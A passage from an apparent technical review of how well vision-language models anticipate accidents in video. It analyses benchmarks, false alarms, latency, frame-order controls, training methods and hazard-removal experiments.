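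Their main statistical evidence is a correlation of 0.64 between First-Act and the share of safe clips with a warning. They describe the relationship as almost linear, but this correlation accounts for only 41% of the variance. With 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.88. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 have the same First-Act score, yet Flash gives false alarms in 27% of safe clips and Opus in 47%, so the models differ in more than their thresholds. A more direct test would vary the threshold of a single model.

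The share of clips with an on-time first warning ranges from 9% to 31% across models and is highest for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, which also detect the most. Higher sensitivity does bring some well-timed warnings, along with many early ones, contrary to Zhao and colleagues' claim that it doesn't produce more correct warnings.

#### Driving against daily life

The gap between driving and daily life may also come from differences in how long the danger lasts. The paper gives Claude Opus 4.7's First-Hit rate for whole domains and for the sources that also supply safe clips, so subtraction gives the rate for the remaining sources.

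| Source | Risky clips | Median time from onset to accident | First warning on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nexar dashcams | 96 | 2.5 s | 6% |
| DADA-2000 dashcams | 105 | 2.1 s | 18% |
| Oops! mishaps | 71 | 2.1 s | 14% |
| Home and surveillance cameras | 130 | 11.9 s (home), 4.8 s (surveillance) | 56% |

Opus did slightly worse on the Oops! clips than on DADA-2000. The Oops! clips count as daily life, but they develop as quickly as car crashes. Most of Opus's advantage in daily life comes from slower hazards. The low score on Nexar may be partly due to its long clips, which leave more time for a premature warning.

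A monitor that goes off at random is more likely to hit a longer hazard. If the hazard starts 8 seconds into the clip, the monitor's First-Hit rate is at best about 5% when the on-time period lasts 1.2 seconds, as is typical of the dashcam clips, and about 31% when it lasts 10.9 seconds, as is typical of the home clips.

The care clips also fit the theory poorly. Zhao and colleagues group care with driving, as domains where a model must work out where a movement is leading. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro's first warning was on time in 48% of care clips, close to the 45% in daily life and far above the 8% in driving. The care clips may be easier for other reasons, since they are generated and their hazards last a median of seven seconds.

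The false alarms support the theory better. Opus gave warnings in many more of the safe drives than of the safe home and surveillance clips, even though the drives are shorter on average (36 seconds against 48). Clip length therefore doesn't explain the difference, and something about ordinary traffic triggers its warnings.

Some onsets are marked late, so some reasonable warnings are counted as early. The published totals don't separate warnings half a second early from those ten seconds early. But late labels can't explain most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's early warnings in driving, since it also gave warnings on 97% of drives in which nothing happened.

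#### Evidence from still images

Models also raise false alarms on still images. *Better Safe Than Sorry?* (Choi, Lee and Song, 2025) introduces VERI, a set of 100 pairs of generated images. Each pair shows an emergency and a safe scene that looks similar, such as a person receiving CPR and a class practising on a mannequin. The researchers asked 17 models whether each scene was dangerous. The models recognised 70% to 100% of the emergencies but called 31% to 96% of the safe scenes dangerous.

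The paper's text gives GPT-4o's false-positive rate as 38%, but its table implies about 54%. GPT-4o recognised 98 of the 100 emergencies, and 64.5% of its "dangerous" answers were correct, so it must have called about 152 images dangerous, including about 54 safe ones.

All 17 models misjudged seven of the safe scenes, including a thunderstorm on a drive-in cinema screen and a poster of a flood. In most errors, though, the models recognised the objects correctly but exaggerated the danger, for example by treating a child's shirt as a choking hazard. Four models had similar results on 25 pairs of real photographs. Error rates would probably be lower on ordinary pictures, because the researchers chose safe scenes that resemble emergencies.

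Choi and colleagues then told four models to answer "dangerous" only if there was a clear and immediate risk. This reduced false alarms but made the models miss more emergencies. A stricter prompt may therefore make a monitor give fewer warnings without making it better at telling danger from safety.

The wording of a question can also raise the alarm rate. Qiu and colleagues cut safe sports videos at the moment of most vigorous movement. GPT-5 indicated danger in 28% of them when asked to describe the situation and in 59% when asked directly whether there was any danger. For Doubao-Seed-1.8, the rate rose from 13% to 88%. The direct question produced similar rates when the models received only the first frame, so these false alarms did not require movement.

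The same direct question also made models look better at anticipating accidents than they were. At the earliest cue in accident videos, Doubao-Seed-1.8 reported a hazard in 88% of clips but named the hazard's direct cause in only 40%.

These results suggest that many false alarms come from what a scene contains and how the prompt is worded, not from the amount of activity. PaSBench-Video can't separate these causes, because it never tests the same model on the last frame alone or on the same frames in a different order.

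### RiskCueBench and AccidentBench

Two other benchmarks test parts of the task. In RiskCueBench, the model gives a single yes or no about whether a risky event is coming. The set has 986 clips: 252 that lead to a car crash, 250 of normal driving, 217 of protests that lead to an incident and 267 of peaceful protests. Luo and colleagues favoured protest videos on which five models disagreed, so the set leans towards hard cases.

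In the paper's results table, Gemini 3 Flash has the highest F1 scores, at 0.69 on crashes and 0.67 on protests, compared with 0.97 for people on protests. The figures in the paper's text are different. There, Qwen3-VL-8B scores highest on crashes, at 0.72, and no model scores above 0.46 on protests.

Even the higher scores are weak evidence of skill. The paper compares the models with random guessing, which scores 0.50 on crashes and 0.44 on protests. But Gemini 3 Flash scores only slightly higher than a model that always answers "yes", which would get about 0.67 on crashes and 0.62 on protests if F1 is calculated for the risky class, as is usual.

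This also limits what the paper's shuffling test can show. Luo and colleagues shuffled the frames, reversed them and swapped the two halves of each clip. F1 stayed between 0.65 and 0.68 on crashes and between 0.57 and 0.59 on protests, and they conclude that the models rely on static content. But at one frame per second, the average crash signal spans only one or two frames, so there is little to reorder. The protest clips are a fairer test because a typical risky one has about six frames. Even there, a model that isn't solving the task with the frames in order has little performance to lose when they are reordered.

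An analysis of 120 wrong answers from Gemini on car clips found reasoning errors in 92.5% and perceptual errors in 38.3%; some had both. In PaSBench-Video, when models misidentified the source of danger, they usually picked the wrong object, which Zhao and colleagues class as a visual failure. The two results are hard to compare because choosing the wrong car could mean that the model didn't detect the right one or that it misjudged which one mattered.

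*AccidentBench* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well a model understands accidents it has already seen. It contains about 2,000 videos and 19,000 multiple-choice questions. Vehicle accidents make up 83% of the set, and the rest shows ships and aircraft. One question is how many moving cars came from the opposite direction in the third accident of a video. Easy questions offer about three broad ranges as answers, medium ones six narrower ranges, and hard ones require the exact answer.

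On vehicle accidents, GPT-5 correctly answered 54.9% of easy questions, 48.3% of medium ones and 37.3% of hard ones. On hard questions about long videos it scored 18.0%, the average of 34% on spatial questions, 10% on questions about the order of events and 10% on questions about intentions. Each of those three scores comes from only about 50 questions. The example question about counting cars has 12 options, so guessing would be right about 8% of the time.

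The models that Gu and colleagues tested are now old. The scores also don't measure whether a model would have warned in time, because the accident is in view. The benchmark is more useful for checking whether a model can keep track of several vehicles, which it must do to name the right source of danger.

### Latency and cost

None of the models tested in PaSBench-Video could have kept up with a live camera. A new window of video arrives every 0.3 seconds, but the fastest model, GPT-5.4 mini, took a median of 3.5 seconds to answer when Zhao and colleagues measured it in May 2026. The slowest 5% of a model's answers typically took at least two to five times as long as its median. Two small Qwen models took more than 100 seconds per window when the team ran them on a single NVIDIA H200, a powerful data-centre processor.

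Running a dozen requests at once would let GPT-5.4 mini start a new decision every 0.3 seconds, but each answer would still arrive 3.5 seconds after the frames. The median lead time in the benchmark is 1.7 seconds, so a typical on-time warning would reach the user after the accident. Slower hazards, such as the infant on the crib rail, leave more time for a warning.

The paper estimates that monitoring one camera for a day would cost up to $12,000 with Claude Opus 4.7, more than $2,000 with other top commercial models, and $49 to $109 with open-weight ones. These estimates assume 28,800 windows a day, or one every 3 seconds. In the benchmark, models make a decision every 0.3 seconds, or 288,000 a day. That rate would cost ten times as much, up to $120,000 a day for Opus and $490 to $1,090 for the open-weight models.

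The cheaper schedule, with one decision every 3 seconds, would also lower the scores. The median driving hazard lasts 2.2 seconds, so a warning with one second to spare has to come in the first 1.2 seconds. There is only a 40% chance that the model makes a decision in that time. The published accuracy and cost therefore apply to different schedules, and a developer should measure both on the schedule the device will use.

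## Testing whether the model uses the sequence or only the last frame

A warning score alone cannot show whether a model follows events or only recognises scenes that look risky. Researchers try to tell which by asking the same question again with different parts of the video removed.

### Four versions of each clip

A developer runs each question with the frames in order, with the same frames shuffled, with the last frame alone, and with no frames. Two differences matter most:

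motion gain = accuracy with ordered frames − accuracy with the last frame alone

order gain = accuracy with ordered frames − accuracy with shuffled frames

The run without frames measures how well the model can guess from the wording of the question. The table gives invented results for three yes-or-no questions, each of which a model answers for many clips.

| Question | Ordered | Shuffled | Last frame | No frames | Motion gain | Order gain |
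|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the power strip overloaded? | 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Is the car moving fast? | 80% | 78% | 60% | 50% | 20 | 2 |
| Did the electrician switch off the power before opening the box? | 85% | 54% | 51% | 50% | 34 | 31 |
| Average | 85% | 74% | 67% | 50% | 18 | 11 |

The averages hide important differences between the questions. The power strip question can be answered from one frame. The car question needs several frames, but their order hardly matters, because the car's positions show how far it travelled even when the frames are shuffled. Only the electrician question depends on the sequence.

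In *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, Rahman (2026) found the same split in TempCompass, a test that uses short videos. On questions about speed, the full video raised accuracy by 11 points over a single frame for both Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL, two families of open models. Showing the frames in order instead of shuffled added only 5 points for Molmo2 and 1 point for Qwen3-VL. On questions about changes, such as in an object's colour, showing them in order added 37 points for both. In driving, shuffled frames could show that a gap is changing quickly but not whether it is closing, so a test of accident warnings should ask about direction as well as speed.

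Models can score well above chance without seeing any frames. On Video-MME, a popular general test where chance is about 25%, *Video-Index* (2026) lists an accuracy of 56.7% with no video, 56.7% with one frame and 70.2% with 32 frames. *TempCore* (2025) gives a lower average of 33.1% without frames for eight weaker models on the same test. Adding three text-only models barely changed that average, so much of the guessing relies on general knowledge rather than familiarity with video.

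Many dashcams print a clock on the picture, which would let a model put shuffled frames back in order, so the developer should crop it out. Timestamps supplied as text should stay in their original places when the frames move. If shuffling changes whether the answer is right in a fifth of the clips, the developer needs about 300 clips to measure the order gain to within five percentage points.

### EgoIntent: better with one frame than with the clip

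In *EgoIntent*, Pan, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran these controls on a task close to anticipation. They divided 32 first-person videos from Ego4D into 3,014 steps of at most ten seconds and ended each clip just before its outcome became visible. Each model had to write what the person was trying to do, why that step mattered to the larger task, and what they would do next. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a human-written reference. On a sample of 320 steps, three human participants averaged 70.7 and the best model, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Turbo, scored 53.8.

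For the controls, the team gave four models 16 frames from each of 640 steps. The table shows the gains on the 100-point scale, with 95% intervals.

| Model | Order gain | Motion gain |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Turbo | −0.3 (−2.3 to 1.7) | −1.4 (−4.5 to 2.0) |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.6 (−1.3 to 2.5) | −7.4 (−9.5 to −5.3) |
| Molmo2-8B | 2.4 (0.8 to 4.1) | −2.7 (−5.0 to −0.1) |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 1.4 (−0.7 to 3.4) | −3.1 (−5.4 to −0.6) |

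Only Molmo2-8B gained reliably from frame order, and the gain was small. Three of the four models did reliably better with the last frame alone than with the whole clip. They scored 34 to 41 points higher with the ordered clips than with a prompt that gave only the name of the scene, so they weren't simply guessing from the setting.

The last frame in this test is unusually informative because it comes just before the outcome, when the person's hands are often already on the object that matters. When Pan and colleagues ended the clips half a second earlier, the average score fell by 3.8 points, more than any model lost from shuffling. Earlier frames may distract the model by showing actions the person has already finished.

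A warning usually has to come before such a frame, because someone needs time to act. Frames from seconds before an accident are more ambiguous, so the last frame's success in EgoIntent may not carry over to warnings.

The team also tried adding 15 seconds of earlier video, which lowered the scores of three models by 3.6 to 6.4 points. But the models still received only 16 frames, so the added history left fewer frames for the current step. Scores fell most on steps shorter than a second. The result is a reason to keep sampling the current step densely when adding history, rather than to leave history out.

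### Watch, Don't Glance: shuffling costs ten points

Frame order mattered much more in *Watch, Don't Glance*, a test by Hanif, Khan and colleagues (2026). Their programs generate 40 kinds of clip, including shell games, gear trains and liquids being poured, and compute the answers from the simulated scene. About 81% of the questions concern something that happens during the clip, such as where a hidden cup went.

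The researchers adjust accuracy for guessing:

adjusted accuracy = (a − b) / (1 − b)

Here a is the model's accuracy and b is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, which is 28.1% overall. Ten adjusted points therefore equal about seven percentage points of unadjusted accuracy.

Shuffling 16 frames lowered Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's score by 10.6 adjusted points and Gemma-4-31B's by 10.1, but the smaller Gemma-4-12B's by only 1.5. In a separate comparison, two Gemma models and Qwen3.8-27B lost 14 to 15 points when they received only the final frame. Some of the Gemma loss came from the models sometimes refusing to answer from a single image, which the scoring counted as wrong.

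Some of the loss from shuffling also has little to do with motion. On questions that don't need motion, such as those about how the scene ends, Gemma-4-31B lost 3.0 points with the final frame alone but 7.3 with shuffled frames. It did worse despite having more frames, probably because shuffling hid which one came last. A monitor also has to identify which frame shows the present. A developer can account for this by adding a run that shuffles every frame except the last.

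#### Why the two results differ

The task explains much of the difference between the two studies' results. Both tested Molmo2-8B with the full clip and with only the last frame. With the clip, the model scored 2.7 points lower in EgoIntent and 6.2 adjusted points higher in Hanif and colleagues' test. A single frame often contains the answer in EgoIntent, but Hanif and colleagues wrote most of their questions so that it wouldn't.

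The effect of frame order also depends on the model, since the two Gemma models differed on identical questions. Gemma-4-12B scored only 15.4 adjusted points with the full video, so its score had less room to fall, but it kept nearly all of those points when the frames were out of order.

Recognising emotions in faces is another task on which general models barely use order. Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* that shuffling the frames lowered the scores of two specialised video models by 15% to 16%, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores by less than 4%. They treat this as a failure of general models. But on one of the two datasets, Gemini scored slightly higher with shuffled frames than either specialist did with ordered ones, so order evidently wasn't necessary to reach the specialists' level there.

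A small gain can therefore mean either that the model doesn't use the sequence or that the last frame already contains the answer. Hanif and colleagues likewise note that a gain near zero on their own measures doesn't establish that a model ignores time. To tell which explanation is right, a test needs clips where no single frame is enough to give the answer.

### TimeBlind: pairs that differ only in time

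*TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 such cases. Each has two videos with nearly the same people, objects and background, but events unfold differently. In one pair, a person shakes a cup in the first video and holds it still in the second. Each case also has two questions, and the right answer to each differs between the two videos.

A model passes a case only if it answers both questions correctly for both videos. Random guessing passes one case in 16. A model that gives the same answers for both videos gets half the answers right but never passes a case. The table shows GPT-5's results at one frame per second.

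| What GPT-5 received | Individual answers correct | Cases passed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered frames | 77.3% | 46.3% |
| Shuffled frames | 49.6% | 3.0% |
| One random frame | 52.2% | 4.5% |
| No frames | 47.3% | 1.5% |

GPT-5 passed 46.3% of cases with the frames in order and almost none with them shuffled, so it clearly uses frame order. But it often fails to use order correctly, since people passed 98.2%. Gemini 3 Pro passed 48.2%, or 56.2% at five frames per second. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. *Video-Index*, from October 2026, reports 70.9% of individual answers correct with 32 frames and 49.2% with one, but scoring individual answers is far more lenient than counting cases passed.

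The models did worst on cases about how an event happens, such as how fast or how forcefully. GPT-5 passed 32% of these cases and Gemini 3 Pro 37%. This is worrying for accident warnings, because a car that is stopping differs from one that isn't in how it moves.

#### Forward or backward?

Opposite labels also expose a model that always gives the same answer. In *Mind the Temporal Gap*, Sreeram, Aasi and colleagues (2026) showed six open models 200 simulated clips of a car driving forward and 200 of one driving backward. With an ordinary prompt, every model called every clip "forward", so each scored 100% on the forward clips, 0% on the backward clips and 50% overall. The models made the same mistake on a small set of real videos.

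The models also had trouble with changes in speed. Qwen3-VL correctly identified 99% of the accelerating cars but only 13% of the decelerating ones. Showing it one labelled example of each raised its overall accuracy on this task from 56% to 77%, but labelled examples barely helped it tell forward from backward motion. Step-by-step instructions for comparing the size of a background object didn't reliably help either.

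Cars usually drive forward, so the models may have been relying on what normally happens. Rahman found a similar bias with reversed TempCompass clips. When shown a reversed time-lapse of a building site, in which the building comes down, models tended to answer that it was going up. A monitor with this bias could miss the unusual cases that matter most, such as a parked lorry rolling backwards.

### Possible causes

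#### Too few frames

Sparse sampling can miss the decisive moment, so denser sampling often helps. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's score on the brief events in *Moment-Video* rose from 20.4% at one frame per second to 29.8% at eight. In TimeBlind, Qwen3-VL-235B improved from 25.8% at one frame per second to 35.0% at five.

But accuracy eventually falls as more frames are added. At ten frames per second, Qwen3-VL-235B fell back to 26.5%, and Gemini 3 Pro fell from 56.2% to 49.7%. Agarwal and colleagues similarly found that two models' accuracy on facial expressions peaked at around five frames per second, then dropped below its level at one frame per second. They suggest that many near-identical frames draw attention away from the few that matter.

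They also had the model first describe in words what happened between the sampled frames, then gave it those descriptions together with the frames. This raised Qwen2.5-VL's F1 score from 0.245 to 0.273 on one dataset and from 0.455 to 0.482 on the other. The gain is modest, and a live monitor would need extra time to write the descriptions.

#### Weak or misleading position signals

A language model can get the order of frames from position codes, which are numbers that mark each token's place in the input. In many models, order also affects the processing because each token can draw only on those before it. *Causality Matters* (2025) found that the position codes of video frames contributed little to the understanding of time in the models it tested.

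Rahman found an exception by reversing the frames but keeping each frame's original position code, so that the pictures ran backwards while the codes ran forwards. On questions about which way something moved, the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL's answers matched the pictures 65% of the time and the codes 5% of the time. Answers from Molmo2 of the same size matched the pictures 8% of the time and the codes 67% of the time.

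Molmo2 relies heavily on its position codes, so weak position codes are not a general explanation. The models gained about equally from seeing video instead of a single frame, so comparing those gains would not have revealed this difference. The test requires access to a model's internals, which rules out commercial models, but developers using those can still check that their software always sends frames and timestamps in the right order.

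#### Motion that never reaches the answer

Some models seem to compute the motion but not use it in their answers. Sreeram and colleagues trained probes on the visual features that Qwen2.5-VL passes to its language model. The probes correctly classified 97.5% of held-out clips as forward or backward, although the model itself had labeled them all forward. Light fine-tuning, which adds a small number of trainable weights, brought all six models to 100% on this task.

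The researchers acknowledge that they ran no single-frame or shuffled controls, so the probes and the fine-tuned models could have picked up differences in how the simulated cars look in individual frames.

*ORDO* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better-controlled evidence, using 164 real clips in which something speeds up or slows down. A probe on the middle layers of Qwen3.5-9B identified which it was in 84% of clips, but the model's own choice between the two was right in only 52%. For Molmo2-8B, a probe on the video tokens reached at most 61%. Molmo2 may not compute the change in speed, or may store it in a form that a simple probe can't find.

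#### Training questions that a still can answer

If most training questions can be answered from one frame, a model can do well in training without learning to follow events. The same is true of some questions about motion. For example, if every training clip of a car speeding up is shorter than every clip of one slowing down, the model can learn to judge by length. To test this explanation directly, Luan and colleagues changed what the training questions required.

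### Training models to use order

#### Rewarding correct answers

Rewarding a model for right answers doesn't necessarily teach it to use time. In *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video—Language Models About Time?*, Sadhu and Cooper (2026) trained four open models with reinforcement learning, using rewards that a program could check. They trained the models on generated videos of colliding objects, puzzles made from real videos, or a mixture. One puzzle was to put shuffled segments back in order.

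They then compared ordered with shuffled frames in 41 combinations of model, training and test set, including the models before training. The 95% interval for the gain from ordering included zero in 38 of them. The other three all showed gains with the same small model, Qwen3-VL-4B. The largest was 12.4 points, after training on the collision videos.

These results don't rule out a benefit from frame order. The typical interval was about ten points wide, so a benefit of a few points could easily go undetected. Shuffled frames still show objects and their condition, and a model can sometimes work out what happened from those. Gains on some questions can also cancel losses on others.

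After training on the collision videos, Qwen3-VL-8B improved by 10.5 points when tested without any frames, while its 4.8-point improvement with ordered frames was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The training had apparently made it better at guessing or at formatting its answers. The training also cut the model's accuracy on one set of questions about real videos from 70.7% to 44.0%. Mixing in the puzzles from real videos reduced that loss to 2.7 points.

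#### Removing the shortcut from the training data

Luan and colleagues' method, ORDO, uses training clips whose answers depend on frame order. If a video of a ball speeding up plays backwards, the ball slows down. Both versions contain exactly the same frames, so a model that ignores order can't tell them apart. In general, for a question q and two possible answers c and c′, the training data must satisfy

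P(M | q, c) = P(M | q, c′)

where M is the set of frames without their order. Any given collection of frames is then equally likely under either answer. Some answers, such as "constant speed", have no reversed partner. For these, the researchers matched the start, end and path of the movement instead, which leaves only slight clues in the unordered frames.

They trained small add-on weights on 4,000 generated clips. They also included real videos on which the model had to keep its original answers, so that it wouldn't lose its existing abilities. The table shows how this and other methods changed Qwen3.5-9B's average accuracy over four tests of motion. Each figure comes from a single training run, except the one for the reordering puzzle, which averages two.

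| Method | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|
| ORDO | +7.9 points |
| Letting the model reason at length before answering | +3.3 |
| Training it to put shuffled segments in order | +3.0 |
| Training on another set of generated motion clips, SynRL | +2.4 |
| Training it to tell forward from reversed video | +0.1 |
| ORDO's clips with their frames shuffled in training | +0.8 |

The last row is the most important comparison because it uses the same clips and answers as ORDO but removes the order. Without the order, the model learned almost nothing. Questions about the same clips that could be answered from unordered frames added only 1.9 points.

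ORDO also raised the order gain of Qwen3.5-9B from 9 points to 29 on TOMATO, a test of fine-grained motion. On TimeBlind, which the team had not used when designing the method, it raised the share of cases passed from 25.0% to 42.7% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 20.2% to 33.3% for Qwen3-VL-8B. These are large improvements for small models, but the scores are still far below human performance.

The team chose the kinds of training clip with the four motion tests in mind, so the average probably overstates the method's benefit somewhat. Every model's score on one of those tests, MotionBench, fell slightly, partly because the models became worse at counting repeated movements. None of the tests measures how well a model warns of accidents, so a developer would still need to check whether better motion understanding leads to fewer missed accidents or false alarms.

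ORDO's condition also allows a model to tell two clips apart using only the last frame. For example, a clip of a car approaching and the same clip in reverse contain identical frames, but the first ends with the car close and the second with the car far away. Clips paired to train a warning system therefore need the same last frame as well.

### Matched pairs for a warning system

The two dashcam clips described at the start, which end on the same frame, would make a good test pair. The model passes if it warns when the gap is closing and stays silent when the gap is steady. If it uses only the last frame, it gives the same answer to both and fails. If it warns at random with probability p, it passes with probability

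p × (1 − p)

which is never more than 25%. A model that passes 80% of such pairs must be using earlier frames.

A failure is informative only if the frames contain the evidence needed to tell the clips apart. The developer should therefore have people judge the same sampled frames the model receives. If people can tell the clips apart, the model is at fault for failing; otherwise, the sampling is. The developer should also check the last frames closely for differences in brake lights, motion blur or shadows, any of which would let a model pass without using the earlier frames.

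Real accident footage will rarely contain two clips with the same last frame, but a driving simulator can produce as many such pairs as needed. People can also act out some pairs safely, because the clips end before any accident. An actor can open a junction box on a dead circuit, once after switching off a breaker on camera and once without. A child can walk behind a parked van with no driver in it, or walk past it and out of view. Li and colleagues had people record 58% of the videos in TimeBlind, so recording several hundred pairs this way is practical.

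## Testing whether the model warns because of the hazard

Real footage rarely includes two clips that differ only in the hazard, but editing software can make such a pair by erasing a vehicle from one copy of a clip. Vasileva did this with 207 dashcam accidents to test whether models would still warn without the road user that caused the accident. Vasileva also compared the models' warnings with people's on unedited footage.

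The study covers 925 real clips, of which 490 are dashcam accidents from MM-AU and the rest are from PaSBench-Video (176 with hazards and 259 without). It tests six models: Nemotron-3.5-Super-VL, GLM-5.3-Flash, Kimi-K3.1-Pro, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Some were only weeks old when the study appeared in November 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September (*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026), and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026).

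### People and models judge the same five seconds

Three unpaid volunteers judged 820 five-second windows from 180 of the clips, using the same 31 frames that the models received. Each window played once at normal speed, and the rater could then replay it or step through the frames. The rater decided whether to warn at the last frame and rated the risk as none, low, medium, high or critical. Raters could not change an answer after seeing more of the clip. On average, a pair of raters agreed on whether to warn in 82% of windows.

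The models had no memory between windows, so an early false alarm could not influence later answers, but they also could not use evidence of a hazard from more than five seconds earlier.

Vasileva's main measure compares the risk rating one second before the labelled hazard onset with the rating half a second after it. A clip scores 1 if the rating rises, 0.5 if it stays the same and 0 if it falls. The within-clip score is the average over all clips, and it would be about 0.5 if the ratings were unrelated to the onset. The table shows this score for two invented monitors on three invented clips.

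| Clip | Jumpy monitor, before → after | Score | Quiet monitor, before → after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van pulls out | high → critical | 1 | none → low | 1 |
| Cyclist swerves | high → high | 0.5 | none → none | 0.5 |
| Lorry brakes | high → high | 0.5 | low → low | 0.5 |
| Average | | 0.67 | | 0.67 |

If "high" or above counts as a warning, the jumpy monitor warns before the onset in every clip and the quiet one never warns, yet they get the same score. The score therefore needs to be read together with how often each model warns.

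People averaged 0.73 on the 150 hazard clips they rated. This is well below 1 partly because half a second of visible danger is often not enough to change someone's mind. When Vasileva replaced the second rating with one from half a second before the accident, the score rose to 0.89.

The labels also lower the score, because people often warned before the labelled onset, and someone who has already noticed the danger may give the same high rating twice. How late the labels seem depends on how many raters must agree. At least one rater warned early in 52% of the dashcam clips, a majority in 29%, and all three in 14%. The last figure is not reliably higher than the 7% for hazard-free clips. In 9% of the dashcam clips, no majority warned at any tested moment, even half a second before the accident.

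All six models scored 0.06 to 0.18 below people on the same clips. The three human raters scored 0.76, 0.68 and 0.77, so a different panel could have produced a noticeably different gap. Astra and Argon, which had the smallest gaps, did about as well as the lowest-scoring rater. The other four models scored reliably below every rater.

### Warning too early or staying silent

Opus 5.5 and GLM-5.3-Flash warned too readily. One second before the labelled onset, they warned in 57% and 47% of clips, while people warned in 25%. Kimi-K3.1-Pro and Nemotron-3.5-Super-VL stayed silent too often. Half a second before the accident, they warned in 59% and 19% of clips, while people warned in 84%. Astra and Argon also warned less often than people at that point, in 69% and 66% of clips.

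In the table, the gap behind people comes from the 150 rated clips. The other columns use all 666 hazard clips or the 1,233 windows from hazard-free clips.

| Model | Gap behind people | Median first warning before the accident | Accidents with no warning beforehand | Hazard-free windows with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.14 | 3.4 s | 3% | 16% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.18 | 3.5 s | 7% | 13% |
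| GPT-6 Astra | 0.06 | 2.1 s | 15% | 9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.06 | 2.0 s | 15% | 7% |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 0.14 | 2.3 s | 21% | 9% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Super-VL | 0.18 | 2.3 s | 52% | 4% |

The longer lead times of Opus and GLM are less impressive than they look. The median hazard in the MM-AU clips lasts 1.7 seconds, so many of their first warnings must have come before the labelled start of the hazard.

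The low false alarm rates on hazard-free clips also need careful interpretation. Claude Opus 4.7 warned in 16% of the windows from those clips but in 57% of the windows just before an onset. Early signs of danger may explain some of that difference, and the setting probably explains some too. Most of the rated hazard clips show driving, while 154 of the 259 hazard-free clips come from home and surveillance cameras, where Opus also gave far fewer false alarms.

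Moving the alarm threshold would probably not fix most of the models. Between one second before the onset and half a second after it, people's average risk rating rose by 0.86 levels on the five-level scale. The ratings of Astra and Argon rose by 0.78, but those of the other four rose by only 0.17 to 0.33, which leaves little difference for a new threshold to detect. The change is most promising for Argon, because half a second before the accident its risk ratings were not reliably lower than people's, yet it warned in 18 percentage points fewer clips than people did. A developer could try triggering the alarm from Argon's risk rating instead of its yes-or-no answer, and then recount the false alarms.

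Some models also answer inconsistently. Vasileva showed each model 801 windows twice and measured agreement between its two decisions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Astra scored 0.93, but GLM scored 0.54 and Nemotron 0.51. Random changes in the answers pull the within-clip score towards 0.5, so part of the gap for GLM and Nemotron may be noise.

A model that gives no warning may still have detected the hazard. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi et al., 2026) tested three other models on pairs of still images that differed only in one edited region. In 78 cases a model judged an unsafe image safe, but in 61 of those it correctly answered a question about what was in the edited region. Kimi and Nemotron may likewise recognise an approaching car without treating it as a reason to warn. Asking them to describe the road ahead in the windows where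 they gave no warning would help show whether they do.

### Removing the hazard from the video

Researchers removed road users from video before multimodal models became common. In *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, Li, Chan and Chen (2020) trained a model to predict from about a second of video whether a driver would stop or go. When it predicted "stop", they masked out one road user at a time and chose the one whose absence raised the score for "go" the most. But they noted that if a driver is waiting behind a car at a red light, removing the car doesn't mean the driver should go.

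A model's answer can also change when an irrelevant road user is removed, so a change doesn't by itself prove that the model had identified the real cause. *CausalAgents* (2022) tested traffic-forecasting models by removing road users that should have made no difference. The accuracy of most forecasts changed by 0.1 metres or less, but some changed by more than a metre, and a few by as much as eight.

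Vasileva chose which road user to remove in two independent ways. A program picked one from the written accident description and the boxes around road users. Meta's Muse-Spark-Open, which was not among the models tested, then received six frames from around the accident and picked the road user without whom it would not have happened. The 207 clips are those where both choices matched. Each clip has five versions:

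1. the original footage
2. a re-encoded copy, with the same resolution and frame rate as the editing model's output
3. an "unchanged" edit, made by telling the editing model, FLUX Video Edit, to alter nothing
4. a recoloured version, in which the road user turns dark blue or bright yellow but keeps its position and movement
5. a removal version, in which the editing model deletes the road user and fills in the background

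All the edited windows end at least half a second before the accident, so none shows the crash.

The removal clips should be compared with the recoloured clips rather than the originals, because an editing model can leave blur or flicker, and a multimodal model might react to that instead of to the missing vehicle. Recolouring leaves similar traces in the same part of the picture. In a typical clip, recolouring changed 45% of the pixels inside the road user's box and removal changed 44%, while both changed 7% outside it. Suppose a model warns in 80% of the originals, 76% of the recoloured clips and 30% of the removal clips. Of the 50-point drop between the originals and the removal clips, 46 points come from removing the hazard and four from the editing.

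The editing made little difference. Half a second before the accident, re-encoding, the unchanged edit and recolouring each shifted a model's warning rate by at most 5.8 points, and none of the shifts was reliably different from zero.

*CCTVBench* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler design. It pairs 305 real accident videos with copies in which a video generator has replaced the accident with normal driving. Because only the copies contain generated footage, a model could in principle tell the two apart by traces left by the generator. A simple classifier could barely do so, with an AUC of 0.57 where guessing gives 0.5, but a large multimodal model may detect traces that a simple classifier misses.

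### How far the warnings fell

Removing the road user lowered every model's warning rate. Half a second before the accident, the fall ranged from 16 percentage points for Nemotron to 62 for Astra. Nemotron's fall was small partly because it gave few warnings to begin with. As a share of each model's warnings on recoloured clips, the fall ranged from 49% (GLM) to 77% (Astra).

Some warnings that seem premature also depended on the vehicle or person that later caused the accident. One second before the labelled onset, removing that road user cut Opus's warning rate by 18.5 points, from 55% in the originals, so about a third of its early warnings depended on that road user. For Astra it was about half. Zhao and colleagues' metrics for PaSBench-Video would count all of these warnings as too early.

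#### Checking the edits

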